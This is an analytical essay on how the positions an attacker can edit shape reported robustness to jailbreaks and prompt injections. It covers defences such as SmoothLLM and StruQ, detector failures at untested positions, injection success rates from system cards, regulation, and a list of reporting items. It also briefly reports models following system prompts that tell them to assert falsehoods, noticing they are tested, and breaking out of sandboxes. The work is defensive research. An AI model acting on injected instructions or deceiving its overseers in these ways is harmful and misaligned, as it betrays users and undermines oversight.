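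The second row doesn't refute the certificate for scattered text either. The attack added 20 tokens, but the defence removed at most two at a time, so at least 18 remained in every version it checked. It also tried only 20 random patterns per prompt, whereas even a proof against two scattered tokens would require checking all 595 ways to remove one or two tokens from a 34-token prompt. The test therefore measured a low-compute approximation of Erase-and-Check that has no guarantee, and ordinary strings at the end also got past it 24% of the time.

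The proof predicts the 0% ASR for strings at the end if the filter recognises the plain requests. Without a proof, no successes in 50 requests would be compatible with a true ASR of up to about 7%.

SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and goes by the majority result. Jeong and colleagues used six copies, each with 5% of the prompt altered. They suggest that spread-out tokens resist this defence better because the surviving tokens can compensate for the damaged ones. That explanation seems incomplete for the swap version, because random changes hit the same share of the added text on average wherever it is. The spread-out attack is also stronger without a defence, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

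The measured effect also depends on the judge. Under the patch version of SmoothLLM, spreading the tokens out added 52 points according to the manual check but only 34 according to GPT-4. The gain is large by either measure, but its size is uncertain.

The other four defences don't target a particular position. The perplexity filter measures how improbable the whole prompt is under GPT-2, a small language model, and rejects prompts that score above a threshold. Meaningless strings exceed the threshold at any position. The result doesn't show that the filter would stop readable adversarial text, which could have a normal score. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, also classifies content as a whole. RPO adds protective text to the prompt, and SafeDecoding changes how the model picks its tokens.

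The small differences in the last three rows are partly specific to ordinary GCG. With three other search methods, spreading the tokens out raised the ASR by 4 to 18 points under SafeDecoding and by 2 to 8 points under Llama-Guard-3. With 50 requests, increases of this size could be due to chance, but the ASR rose in all six comparisons. A defence that scores the whole prompt can still be somewhat weaker at some positions than at others.

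The tests were fairly demanding because the search ran with the defence in place and continued whenever the defence blocked a candidate. Jeong and colleagues say this is also why some ASRs were higher with a defence than without one. The defence blocked some of the false successes that had ended undefended searches early, so the search went on to find better attacks.

### Training on patches in one place

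Defences that learn from examples have no proof to mark where their protection ends. The clearest evidence that training at one position may not transfer to others comes from image classifiers. Rao and colleagues trained small networks on images with adversarial patches and varied only how they placed the patches. They then attacked each network with new patches at one fixed spot, at random spots, and at spots chosen by a search. The patches covered about 6% of the image and stayed out of its centre, to avoid hiding the object. These are the error rates on German traffic signs:

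| Patches used in training | Fixed spot | Random spots | Optimised spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Meaningless, at random spots | 6.7% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, at the fixed spot | 3.0% | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial, at random spots | 3.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, at optimised spots | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

The network trained on adversarial patches at one fixed spot looked almost perfectly robust there, because patches added few errors to the 2.1% of signs it misread without any patch. When patches appeared at random spots, it misread most signs and did worse than a network trained on meaningless patches in varied places, so varying the location of the training patches helped more against randomly placed patches than making them adversarial.

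The fixed position was also a poor place to test, because even the undefended network failed on only 12.5% of images there. A tester who used only that position would have concluded that the problem was modest and the defence effective. Both conclusions would have been wrong for an attacker who could move the patch.

The attack had 33 restarts per image in every column, so extra attempts don't explain the gap. All 33 used the same location in the fixed-position test, while each restart in the random test apparently drew a new one, and one successful restart was enough for the attack to count as a success. The "random" figures are therefore closer to measuring whether the attack works in at least one of the positions tried than how well it works in an average position. This may be why searching for better locations added so little.

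Training on optimised locations isn't always worth the extra computation. When Rao and colleagues gave each training method the same amount of computation, the network trained with random placement had an error rate of 36% against optimised patches on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, compared with 57% and 63% for two networks trained with location searches. On the traffic signs, one of the two search methods still did better than random placement (10% error compared with 20%). In the main experiment, none of the networks trained at random or optimised locations lost accuracy on clean images.

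Wang and Bansal raised the same concern in 2018 for models that answer questions about a text passage. If the misleading sentence always comes last in the training data, a model can learn to ignore the last sentence instead of learning to recognise misleading ones.

### Detectors of planted instructions

A detector of indirect prompt injections checks a document for planted instructions before the main model reads it. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained separate detectors on documents with the instruction at the start, in the middle or at the end. Each detector worked well at the position it was trained on, but those trained on the start or the end caught far fewer injections at other positions. The detector trained on the middle transferred better, but not well enough for them to recommend training on that position alone.

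They therefore trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on a mixed set in which 15% of documents had the instruction at the start, 30% in the middle and 15% at the end, and the rest were clean. It caught at least 92% of planted instructions at every position, even in documents from a different collection, but it also flagged 12% of clean documents from that collection.

Detectors from other developers caught far more attacks at some positions than at others in tests by Chen and colleagues. One attack, fake completion, uses planted text that makes it look as if the model has already finished the user's task. Meta's Prompt-Guard caught 40% of these attacks at the start of a document, 86% in the middle and 71% at the end. Against a different attack, Protect AI's detector caught 64% at the start but only 29% in the middle and 28% at the end.

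A position with a lower detection rate isn't always more dangerous, because the main model may also be less likely to obey an instruction there. With no defence, fake completion succeeded against Llama 3-8B 33% of the time at the start and 76% at the end. If Prompt-Guard's misses are unrelated to whether the model obeys, about 20% of attacks at the start would get through and succeed (60% missed × 33% successful), compared with about 22% at the end (29% × 76%), so the end would be at least as dangerous even though the detector is much better there.

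Chen and colleagues also measured the ASR directly for complete defences, on 900 documents. These are the results for fake completion against Llama 3-8B:

| Defence | Start | Middle | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 35% | 76% | 48% |
| StruQ (extra training of the main model) | 1% | 18% | 75% | 31% |
| User's request repeated after the document | 12% | 7% | 12% | 10% |
| Detector removes suspicious sentences | 7% | 0.1% | 14% | 7% |
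| Trained model finds and removes the instruction | 13% | 19% | 2% | 11% |

StruQ almost eliminated successful attacks at the start but did not reduce them at the end, where the attack was already strongest. On average, it stopped about a third of successful attacks, but an attacker who always uses the end would succeed about as often as without the defence. The same pattern appeared on the two other models in the study.

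StruQ's failure depended on the type of attack as well as its position. Against a plain planted instruction at the end, StruQ cut the ASR from 47% to under 1%. Chen and colleagues had trained it on plain instructions but not on fake completion. It therefore handled a familiar attack at the end and an unfamiliar one at the start, but not an unfamiliar one at the end. Testing only one attack at each position, or each attack at only one position, could miss this failure.

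The last row shows that mixing positions in training doesn't guarantee equal protection. For this defence, Chen and colleagues placed every training instruction at the start, middle and end in turn, so the positions were equally common. Yet the trained model removed 98% of fake completions at the end, 62% at the start and 42% in the middle.

### Why another detector hardly varied by position

*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the instruction's position had almost no effect on detection. The detector classified 99.9% of documents correctly with the instruction at the beginning or end, and 99.6% with it in the middle. On 2,000 documents, that is two errors versus eight. In the hardest test, which used news articles and a different set of instructions, accuracy ranged from 96.9% to 97.4% across positions.

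Their method may be one reason. They pass the document to an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1-8B and record its internal state and how its parameters would need to change to make it answer "Sure". A small classifier then learns from only 200 examples to tell whether the document contains an instruction. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 74% when they used the base version of Llama, which lacks training in following instructions, so most of the useful signal comes from what the large model had already learned. That model had presumably seen instructions in many places. The detectors in the single-position test by Chen and colleagues had to learn the task from thousands of examples with the instruction always in the same place, which made position a useful shortcut.

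The training data may matter just as much. Wen and colleagues say they inserted instructions at varying positions, but their results for the middle are identical to their main results on all four test sets. This suggests the main tests used only the middle, and perhaps the training did too. If the training positions were mixed, Wen and colleagues did not test transfer to a new position. If the training used only the middle, their result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that training on the middle transfers best.

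The two studies also scored their detectors differently. Wen and colleagues inserted plain instructions into the text and report accuracy over clean and attacked documents together. Chen and colleagues report the share of attacked documents that the detector caught, and for the single-position test they give the result for the attack the detector handled worst. A weakness to only one kind of attack, like StruQ's, would therefore show up in Chen and colleagues' results but not in an average over plain instructions.

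A fairer comparison would be to train both kinds of detector only on instructions at the start and test them on the same attacks at the end. If the detector that reads Llama's internal state still caught nearly all the attacks, its accuracy would be due to the method. If it failed too, the high accuracy reported so far would depend on where the training instructions were.

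## What do developers' robustness reports say about editable positions?

Developers publish most of their robustness figures in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before release. The most detailed cards break down prompt-injection results by surface, by number of attempts and by whether the tests included safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that screens an agent's actions. Readers learn much more from this breakdown than from a single attack success rate (ASR). But a surface only roughly describes the editable set. Readers can learn from a label such as "browser" what kind of place the attacker could write in, but not where on the page the text sat or who chose the spot.

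In their headline claims about jailbreaks, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly compare a model with an earlier one, and these comparisons are harder to tie to any particular attacker.

### Injection results by surface

Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much this detail matters. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the card gives separate success rates for each surface, number of attempts and safeguard setting. The table below adds later results for four other models. Those for Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 come from VentureBeat, and those for Claude Fable 5 come from the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The Claude Opus 5 results come from two accounts of that model's card, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and security writer Schneier's (2026) post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

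| Model | Surface | Conditions | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, no outside safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt, no outside safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, no outside safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Per attempt, no outside safeguards | 31.5% |
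| Opus 4.8 | Browser | With safeguards | 0.5% |
| Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attack, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | Coding, tool use and graphical interface combined | 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | Coding, tool use and graphical interface combined | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Connectors | Attacks already known to OpenAI | Given as a robustness score |

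Attackers could hijack Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface 17.8% of the time on the first try, but Anthropic could have truthfully reported a 0% attack success rate if it had tested the model only on coding. The model also used extended reasoning in the graphical test, which may explain some of the gap.

Retries raised the attack success rate in the graphical setting from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% after 200, much less than they would have if every scenario were equally vulnerable. In that case, independent attempts would have breached over 99% of scenarios within 24 tries. So some scenarios were easy to breach, while about a fifth withstood all 200 tries. A developer could learn a lot from what those resistant scenarios had in common.

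The number of scenarios was probably small. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14, and no smaller number of scenarios gives both. If there were 14, the 95% interval for the first rate is roughly 50% to 95%. The results with and without safeguards would then differ by only three scenarios, which could easily be due to chance.

Coding results from different cards don't form a clear trend either. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0%, but Digital Applied gives 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 may have been less robust than Opus 4.6, or Anthropic may have attacked it with a stronger method or in different scenarios. A series of cards from one developer can therefore mislead readers who assume the test stayed the same.

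The 0.41% is also ambiguous, because it could be a share of scenarios or of individual attempts. If it is a share of scenarios, the test must have included at least 241 of them, since one success in fewer scenarios would give a higher rate. It is more likely a share of attempts. In that case, an attacker with 200 independent tries per scenario could breach up to 56% of scenarios, or fewer if the successes were concentrated in a few. Anthropic avoided this ambiguity for Opus 4.8 in the browser by reporting both rates.

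### With and without safeguards

Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in the browser from 31.5% to 0.5%, with the same model weights in both cases. The lower rate applies to products that run with those safeguards. A company that builds its own browser agent on the model without equivalent protection should plan for a rate closer to 31.5%.

Even a 0.5% success rate isn't negligible if it is per attempt and attackers can keep trying. Over a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be up to 39%.

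The model's settings also affected the attack success rate. With safeguards on and reasoning off, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to zero across all 129 browser environments. Opus 5 also scored zero across 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder presented as a possible solution to the problem. But because Opus 4.8 had already reached zero in one configuration, readers can't tell whether Opus 5's result is an improvement without knowing which configuration produced it. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, even in scenarios like those tested.

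Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic also tested whether users could misuse Opus 5.5 as an agent, and says it ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The released product also has a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The misuse results don't show how well this classifier works. Because it checks actions, it could work wherever the harmful instruction came from, an advantage over detectors trained on text at one position.

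In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic helpfully commits to stating clearly which of the two each evaluation used. However, it describes Mythos 5.1 inconsistently, in one place as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1 for biology and cybersecurity, and in another as having no safeguards. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark, but how to interpret that result depends on whether any filter was running.

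### What the 2.0% for Opus 5 means

The 0.2% and 2.0% for Opus 5 also come from that external benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI). The Japanese technology site TechFeed describes it as a joint project of Anthropic, the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It uses 1,130 attack patterns in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

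Averaged over this benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts hijacked Opus 5 about 2% of the time. That is a clear improvement on Opus 4.8, which was hijacked 5.5% of the time with the same number of attempts.

The average could hide one very weak surface, though. If the scenarios count equally, 2.0% of 28 is 0.56 of a scenario, so the figure can't be the share of scenarios that an attacker breached at least once in a single run of the test. It must average over repeated runs or different attacks. The same average could come from a small risk everywhere or a large risk in one place. The published rate for a single attempt offers a rough check, if attempts are independent:

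| Where the successes occur | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in all 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| All in one scenario, at 5.6% per attempt | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Published result | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The published result is closer to the second row. In that case, an attacker who could choose the weak scenario would succeed about 58% of the time within 15 attempts, while all other attackers would always fail.

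This evidence is only suggestive because the 0.2% is rounded. If the exact rate were 0.15%, equal risk in all scenarios would give 2.2% after 15 attempts, close to the published figure. Differences between strong and weak attacks within the same scenario would also lower the 15-attempt rate. A breakdown by scenario would show whether risk differs between scenarios, and a breakdown by placement within each scenario would show whether an attacker could do better by moving the text.

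The 2.0% comes from a collection of 1,130 attacks, so it doesn't cover an attacker who develops new text specifically against Opus 5. Better wording can change the result a great deal. In tests by Guo and colleagues, a trained attacker's injections succeeded in a third of cases against an agent that had resisted every standard wording. The 2.0% also doesn't cover a user who types a harmful request into the chat window, because the benchmark's attacker writes only in material that the agent reads.

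The measurement also doesn't cover an outsider who makes more than 15 attempts. At 0.2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be at most 18%. That limit is reassuring if the attacker sends the same few emails to one inbox, but less so if the attacker can target thousands of inboxes and needs only one success.

### Comparing two developers

The same benchmark gives the best available comparison between developers, because every model faces the same scenarios and number of attempts. Schneier quotes these results for 15 attempts:

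| Model | Developer | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Small differences in the test are unlikely to explain such a large gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between the two OpenAI models is too small to interpret without a confidence interval, and Anthropic calls them comparable.

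Anthropic helped build the benchmark, so its researchers could have prepared their models for this kind of test. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic also explains that its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards, and that it sometimes ran the tests itself. A fair ranking would require one tester to run all the models with equivalent safeguards. The results are good evidence that Claude models resist these particular attacks better, but weaker evidence about attacks designed separately for each model.

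Figures from the developers' separate tests are much harder to compare. VentureBeat set Anthropic's browser results for Opus 4.8 beside OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had tested known attacks on connectors, which link a chatbot to outside services, and reported a robustness score where higher is better. Anthropic reported the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

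Converting a robustness score into an attack success rate doesn't make two tests equivalent. Suppose a model scores 95% on connectors, which means that 5% of attacks succeed. That rate can't be compared with Opus 4.8's browser-agent rates of 0.5% with safeguards and 31.5% without them, because a browser agent and a connector read different material. A model can also do well on known attacks because its developer has already trained it to resist them.

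Google has published more about how its attackers work than about where they can write. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attacks that search for effective wording in ordinary language. For one of them, Google assumes that the attacker can see the system's text output but not the probabilities behind it. A success rate from this method could still be a fixed-position ASR, because an attack can search over wording without searching over placement.

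### Jailbreak claims and system prompts

In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI says the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. It bases this on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. Longer trajectories are relevant here because a user who can send many messages has more places to write than one who can send a single request.

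The claim ranks two models without giving either one's success rate. It also can't be combined with Sol's 20.0% on the injection benchmark to estimate Astra's result there, because the two results concern different attackers and a model can improve against one without improving against the other.

Anthropic considers the cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 5.5 about as robust to jailbreaks as those on Fable 5.1. It makes the same comparison for Fable 5.2, which it released on November 9, 2026, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported. For Fable 5.1 itself, Anthropic's main statement is that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring these claims are for all three models therefore depends on how thoroughly testers searched for jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and which parts of the input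 they could edit.

On September 9, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The revision concerns tests of the model's own conduct, but the same caveat applies to a search that finds no serious jailbreak.

Fable 5.2 also blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing on Anthropic's products. This is good for legitimate users if the blocks it avoided were false alarms. But block counts from ordinary use can't show whether the new safeguards miss more attacks, so the claim that they are equally robust needs a separate test with the same attacks and editable positions as before.

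Anthropic's results for system prompts are more informative about editable positions. In Anthropic's tests, the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface (API) with no system prompt, both in single requests and in longer conversations. Mythos 5.1 also improved with these instructions.

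A claude.ai user can't edit that system prompt, but a company using the API normally writes its own. The same harmful request can therefore succeed more often for the API customer than for the chat user. A card that gives both results covers two of the attackers in the email-assistant example. If it gave only the chat result, the model would look safer than it is for API customers.

The system prompt can also carry an attack. Anthropic found that, when the harm seemed low, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that told it to assert something false. Only someone who controls the system prompt could exploit this.

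### What outside evaluators report

Gray Swan's benchmarks show why outside evaluators need to state the number of attempts. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The same model could look almost safe or very unsafe depending on which figure a reader saw. If all cases had been equally vulnerable, the ASR would have been about 99% after 100 attempts, so some cases were much harder to break than others, as with Opus 4.6.

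The difference between 63% for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't show that the risk fell by a factor of 30, because the first figure allows 100 attempts and the second only 15. The benchmark may also have changed, since the current one replaced Agent Red Teaming, on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Replacing a test that has become too easy makes sense, but the old and new scores can't be compared unless the evaluator runs some older models on the new test, as happened with Opus 4.8.

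The IPI benchmark specifies surfaces and attempts, and it is more independent than a developer's private test because two government institutes helped build it. But its headline figure combines coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The coding result is more useful to a buyer who needs only a coding agent, because the combined rate could be higher or lower than the rate for coding alone.

Outside testing of a model may not cover its resistance to injections. The UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Help Net Security mentions them in connection with unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations, such as breaking out of a restricted computing environment. Those tests concern what the model does on its own initiative, so they can't support a claim about how it responds to text that an attacker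 plants.

Evaluators may also test a different version of a model from the one customers get. Anthropic states that outside evaluators work with various versions of its models, some with harmlessness training and some without. The commentator thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR received an early version with stronger AI research abilities than the final model. An attack success rate measured on an early version might not apply to the released one, even if the attacker could edit the same positions in both.

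Realism is a growing problem for every kind of test. Help Net Security reported that, among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often voiced suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An injection in an obviously artificial place, such as a lone command in an otherwise empty file, could make a model more suspicious than the same text in a long, ordinary email thread. If so, the tester's choice of placement would also affect the result by revealing the test. A simple check would be to compare how often a model voices suspicion at each placement.

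## What should a robustness claim say about editable positions?

No major rule or standard explicitly requires developers to state which positions the attacker could edit. The six relevant ones are the EU's AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the ISO/IEC 24029 standards on neural networks, and the frontier-model laws of California and New York.

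| Rule or standard | Binding? | When it applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 and Annex IV | Yes, for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | An appropriate level of robustness, with documented tests |
| Code of practice, safety and security chapter | No, but it is a way to comply with binding rules | The underlying rules have applied since August 2025 | Tests that match what misusers could do |
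| NIST taxonomy | No | Published March 2025 | Terms for attacks and advice on testing defences |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Not by itself | Parts published from 2021 | Methods for assessing neural networks |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for frontier developers | Since January 2026 | Published accounts of catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for frontier developers | From January 2027 | Similar disclosures |

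### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's robustness duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants. The 2024 text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities. Developers must also take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act doesn't clearly define these three terms.

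Article 15 requires developers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but does not require the same for robustness. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions to give the level of robustness that the developer tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. An attacker's freedom to choose the placement seems to be such a circumstance, but neither article mentions it.

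The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly covers a stranger who plants instructions in an email. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a legitimate user who tries to jailbreak the assistant. A developer who tested only the stranger's attack could therefore believe the test covered everything Article 15 requires.

The Act also requires technical documentation, mainly for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the test procedures, robustness metrics, signed and dated test reports, and cybersecurity measures, but not the attacker's editable set. The most useful item for a regulator may be the required explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate, because a developer who tested only one fixed placement would have trouble justifying that choice if attackers can pick their own.

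These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

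One reason the regulation gives for the delay is the late preparation of technical standards, so there is still time to include the editable set in them. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and the Commission is also due to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. National guidance could also cover the editable set. For example, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a robustness guideline with a part on certifying models and an annex of metrics and tests.

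### The code of practice and other standards

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The code applies to providers of the models, not to AI systems built on them, so it would cover the model behind an email assistant but not the assistant as a separate product.

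The code comes closest of the six to requiring a realistic editable set. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign it must bring out a model's abilities with methods that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected use. If anyone can download the model, misusers can write the start of its answer, so a test that matches their capabilities should arguably include prefills. But this is an inference, and the institute's examples of methods, such as extra computing time, tools and fine-tuning, don't include editable positions.

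NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary and sets no legal standard. It classifies attackers of predictive systems by six capabilities, including control of the data that a deployed model receives. An attacker who can change one pixel has this capability, as does one who can change the whole image. For generative systems, the taxonomy separates attackers who can query the model from those who control material it reads. This roughly distinguishes the email assistant's user from an outside sender, but it doesn't distinguish a sender who controls the subject line from one who controls only the body.

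The taxonomy's advice on testing is more demanding. Vassilev and colleagues recommend strong attacks adapted to the defence, because researchers have often tested defences against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them later. Even a test that adapts the attack's wording can confine the attack to one position chosen by the tester, so a robustness claim still needs to state where the attack was placed.

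The ISO/IEC 24029 series includes a part on formal methods, which prove properties of a neural network mathematically. Any such proof must define the inputs it covers, so a claim based on a proof at least implies which positions are editable, whereas a claim based only on attacks need not.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to publish documents describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers can include jailbreak tests in these documents, but neither law specifies how to report a success rate.

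### Nine things to state

Two honest testers could get different robustness figures for the same model by making different choices. A robustness claim should report any such choice and how much of the result could be due to chance. The following list is based on this reasoning, not on a formal standard.

| What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Which positions were editable and which were fixed | Applying the figure to an attacker who can write somewhere else |
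| Who chose the placement | Treating the tester's convenient spot as the attacker's best one |
| What change was allowed at each position | Assuming the model resists edits that nobody tried |
| How many placements the tester searched, and how | Comparing a search of four places with a search of thousands |
| How many attempts each input received | Comparing a single attempt with the best of a hundred |
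| Which statistic the figure is | Reading an average as a worst case |
| Whether undelivered attacks count | Treating an instruction the agent never read as one it resisted |
| Which editable positions went untested | Treating an untested position as a safe one |
| Sample size and confidence interval | Treating no successes in a small test as no risk |

These errors can be large. Widening the editable set raised the attack success rate (ASR) on gpt-oss-120B from 25% to 100%. Rao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier against patches at one spot, and it misclassified most signs when the patches moved.

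Developers should list fixed and untested positions separately. A position is fixed if the attacker cannot edit it, which the developer can verify by checking who has write permission. A position is untested if the attacker can edit it but the tester did not. For example, if a developer tests only email bodies and the attacker is an outside sender, the system prompt is fixed but attachments are untested. Listing both as "out of scope" would hide the fact that the attacker can edit the attachments.

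The allowed changes matter even when the attacker can edit the whole input. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, in which attackers had used simple edits such as cropping, masking and blurring. A test that let the attacker change every pixel very slightly would have had the same editable set but provided no evidence about these edits.

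If the attack involves a search, a robustness claim should state separately how many times the attacker may query the model while developing the attack and how many finished attacks they may try. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker could make all of these queries on a private copy or a test account and then make only one attempt on the real target.

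A low ASR can still mean many successful attacks on a large service, because many attackers may each try once. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. At a 0.5% success rate, more than 400 of those attempts would have worked.

These nine items cover only the details that matter because of the choice of editable positions. A complete claim also needs to state the model version, the safeguards that were running, what the attacker knew, and the judge's criteria for success.

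### A statement for an image classifier

PatchMap, the dataset in which Kimhi and colleagues moved ready-made patches across photographs, shows how two accurate claims can give opposite impressions. The large "Plate" patch had an attack success rate of 32% at preset locations on an ordinary ResNet-50, so a developer could write that the model "resists 68% of patch attacks". But the patch succeeded in at least one location on 84% of correctly classified images, leaving only 16% that resisted it at every location tested.

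The short claim also misstates what the researchers counted. The 68% is a share of images and not of attacks, and it leaves out images that the model already misclassified without a patch. It covers one patch pattern, while "patch attacks" suggests all of them. A full statement based on the published results could read:

> These results are for a standard ResNet-50 on 224 × 224 pixel photographs. The attacker can paste one 50 × 50 pixel patch anywhere inside the image but can't change any other pixels. The patch has a published pattern, "Plate", which the attacker can't alter or rotate. Of the images that the model labels correctly without a patch, 68% keep the correct label when the tester uses the best of four preset locations. At random locations, 61% do on average. Only 16% keep the correct label at every location in a search that moves the patch in steps of two pixels. The search tries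 about 7,700 locations per image, a quarter of all those available, once each. Every test image contains the whole patch, so there are no delivery failures. The tests don't cover the remaining locations, several patches at once, or patterns made for this model. The number of images and the confidence intervals are not available.

A 50-pixel patch fits in 175 positions along each side of the image, or 30,625 in total. Moving it two pixels at a time leaves about 88 positions per side, which gives the figure of roughly 7,700. (The grid has 12,544 points, but the patch would stick out of the frame at many of them.) Testing the remaining locations could only reveal more successful attacks, so the true share of images that resist the patch at every location is probably 16% or less.

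Even this statement is incomplete, because Kimhi and colleagues don't specify whether "best of four preset offsets" means the one offset that worked best over all the images or the best offset for each image. The first would be a best-single-position ASR over four placements, and the second would be an any-position ASR.

For a summary page, the developer could shorten the statement to one sentence and still make clear that the result depends on who controls the placement: "68% of correctly classified images keep their label when this patch is placed at preset locations, but only 16% do when the attacker can search for the best location on each image."

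A more informative report could use the same data to plot the share of images on which the patch succeeds at more than a fraction q of locations, as Kimhi and colleagues did. The curve's height at q = 0 is the any-position ASR, and the area under it is the average-position ASR. The curve also shows how the risk varies across images.

The two published rates already give part of this information. The "Plate" patch has an average ASR of 39% and an any-position ASR of 84%, so on images where it works somewhere, it works at about 46% of locations on average (0.39 ÷ 0.84). The figure for the "electric guitar" patch is about 34% (0.32 ÷ 0.94). "Plate" therefore needs less precise placement than "electric guitar" on the images it can fool. This assumes that the average and any-position rates come from similar sets of images.

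### A statement for an email agent

The second example uses invented figures. A developer tests whether a stranger's email can make an assistant forward a private message:

> An outside sender who could write only the body of one email succeeded in 12 of 200 test tasks, or 6% (95% interval 3% to 10%). The sender could not edit the subject line, address fields, other emails, user's request or system prompt. The sender made one attempt per task, using the same standard wording at the end of the body, the placement that had worked best on a separate set of tasks. The assistant never opened the email in 40 of the tasks, and the success rate in the other 160 was 7.5%. Trying the start, middle and end of the body once each raised the overall rate to 9%, compared with 8% for three attempts at the end. The tests covered the released version with its safeguards on, but not attachments, calendar invitations,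 or wording developed specifically against this assistant.

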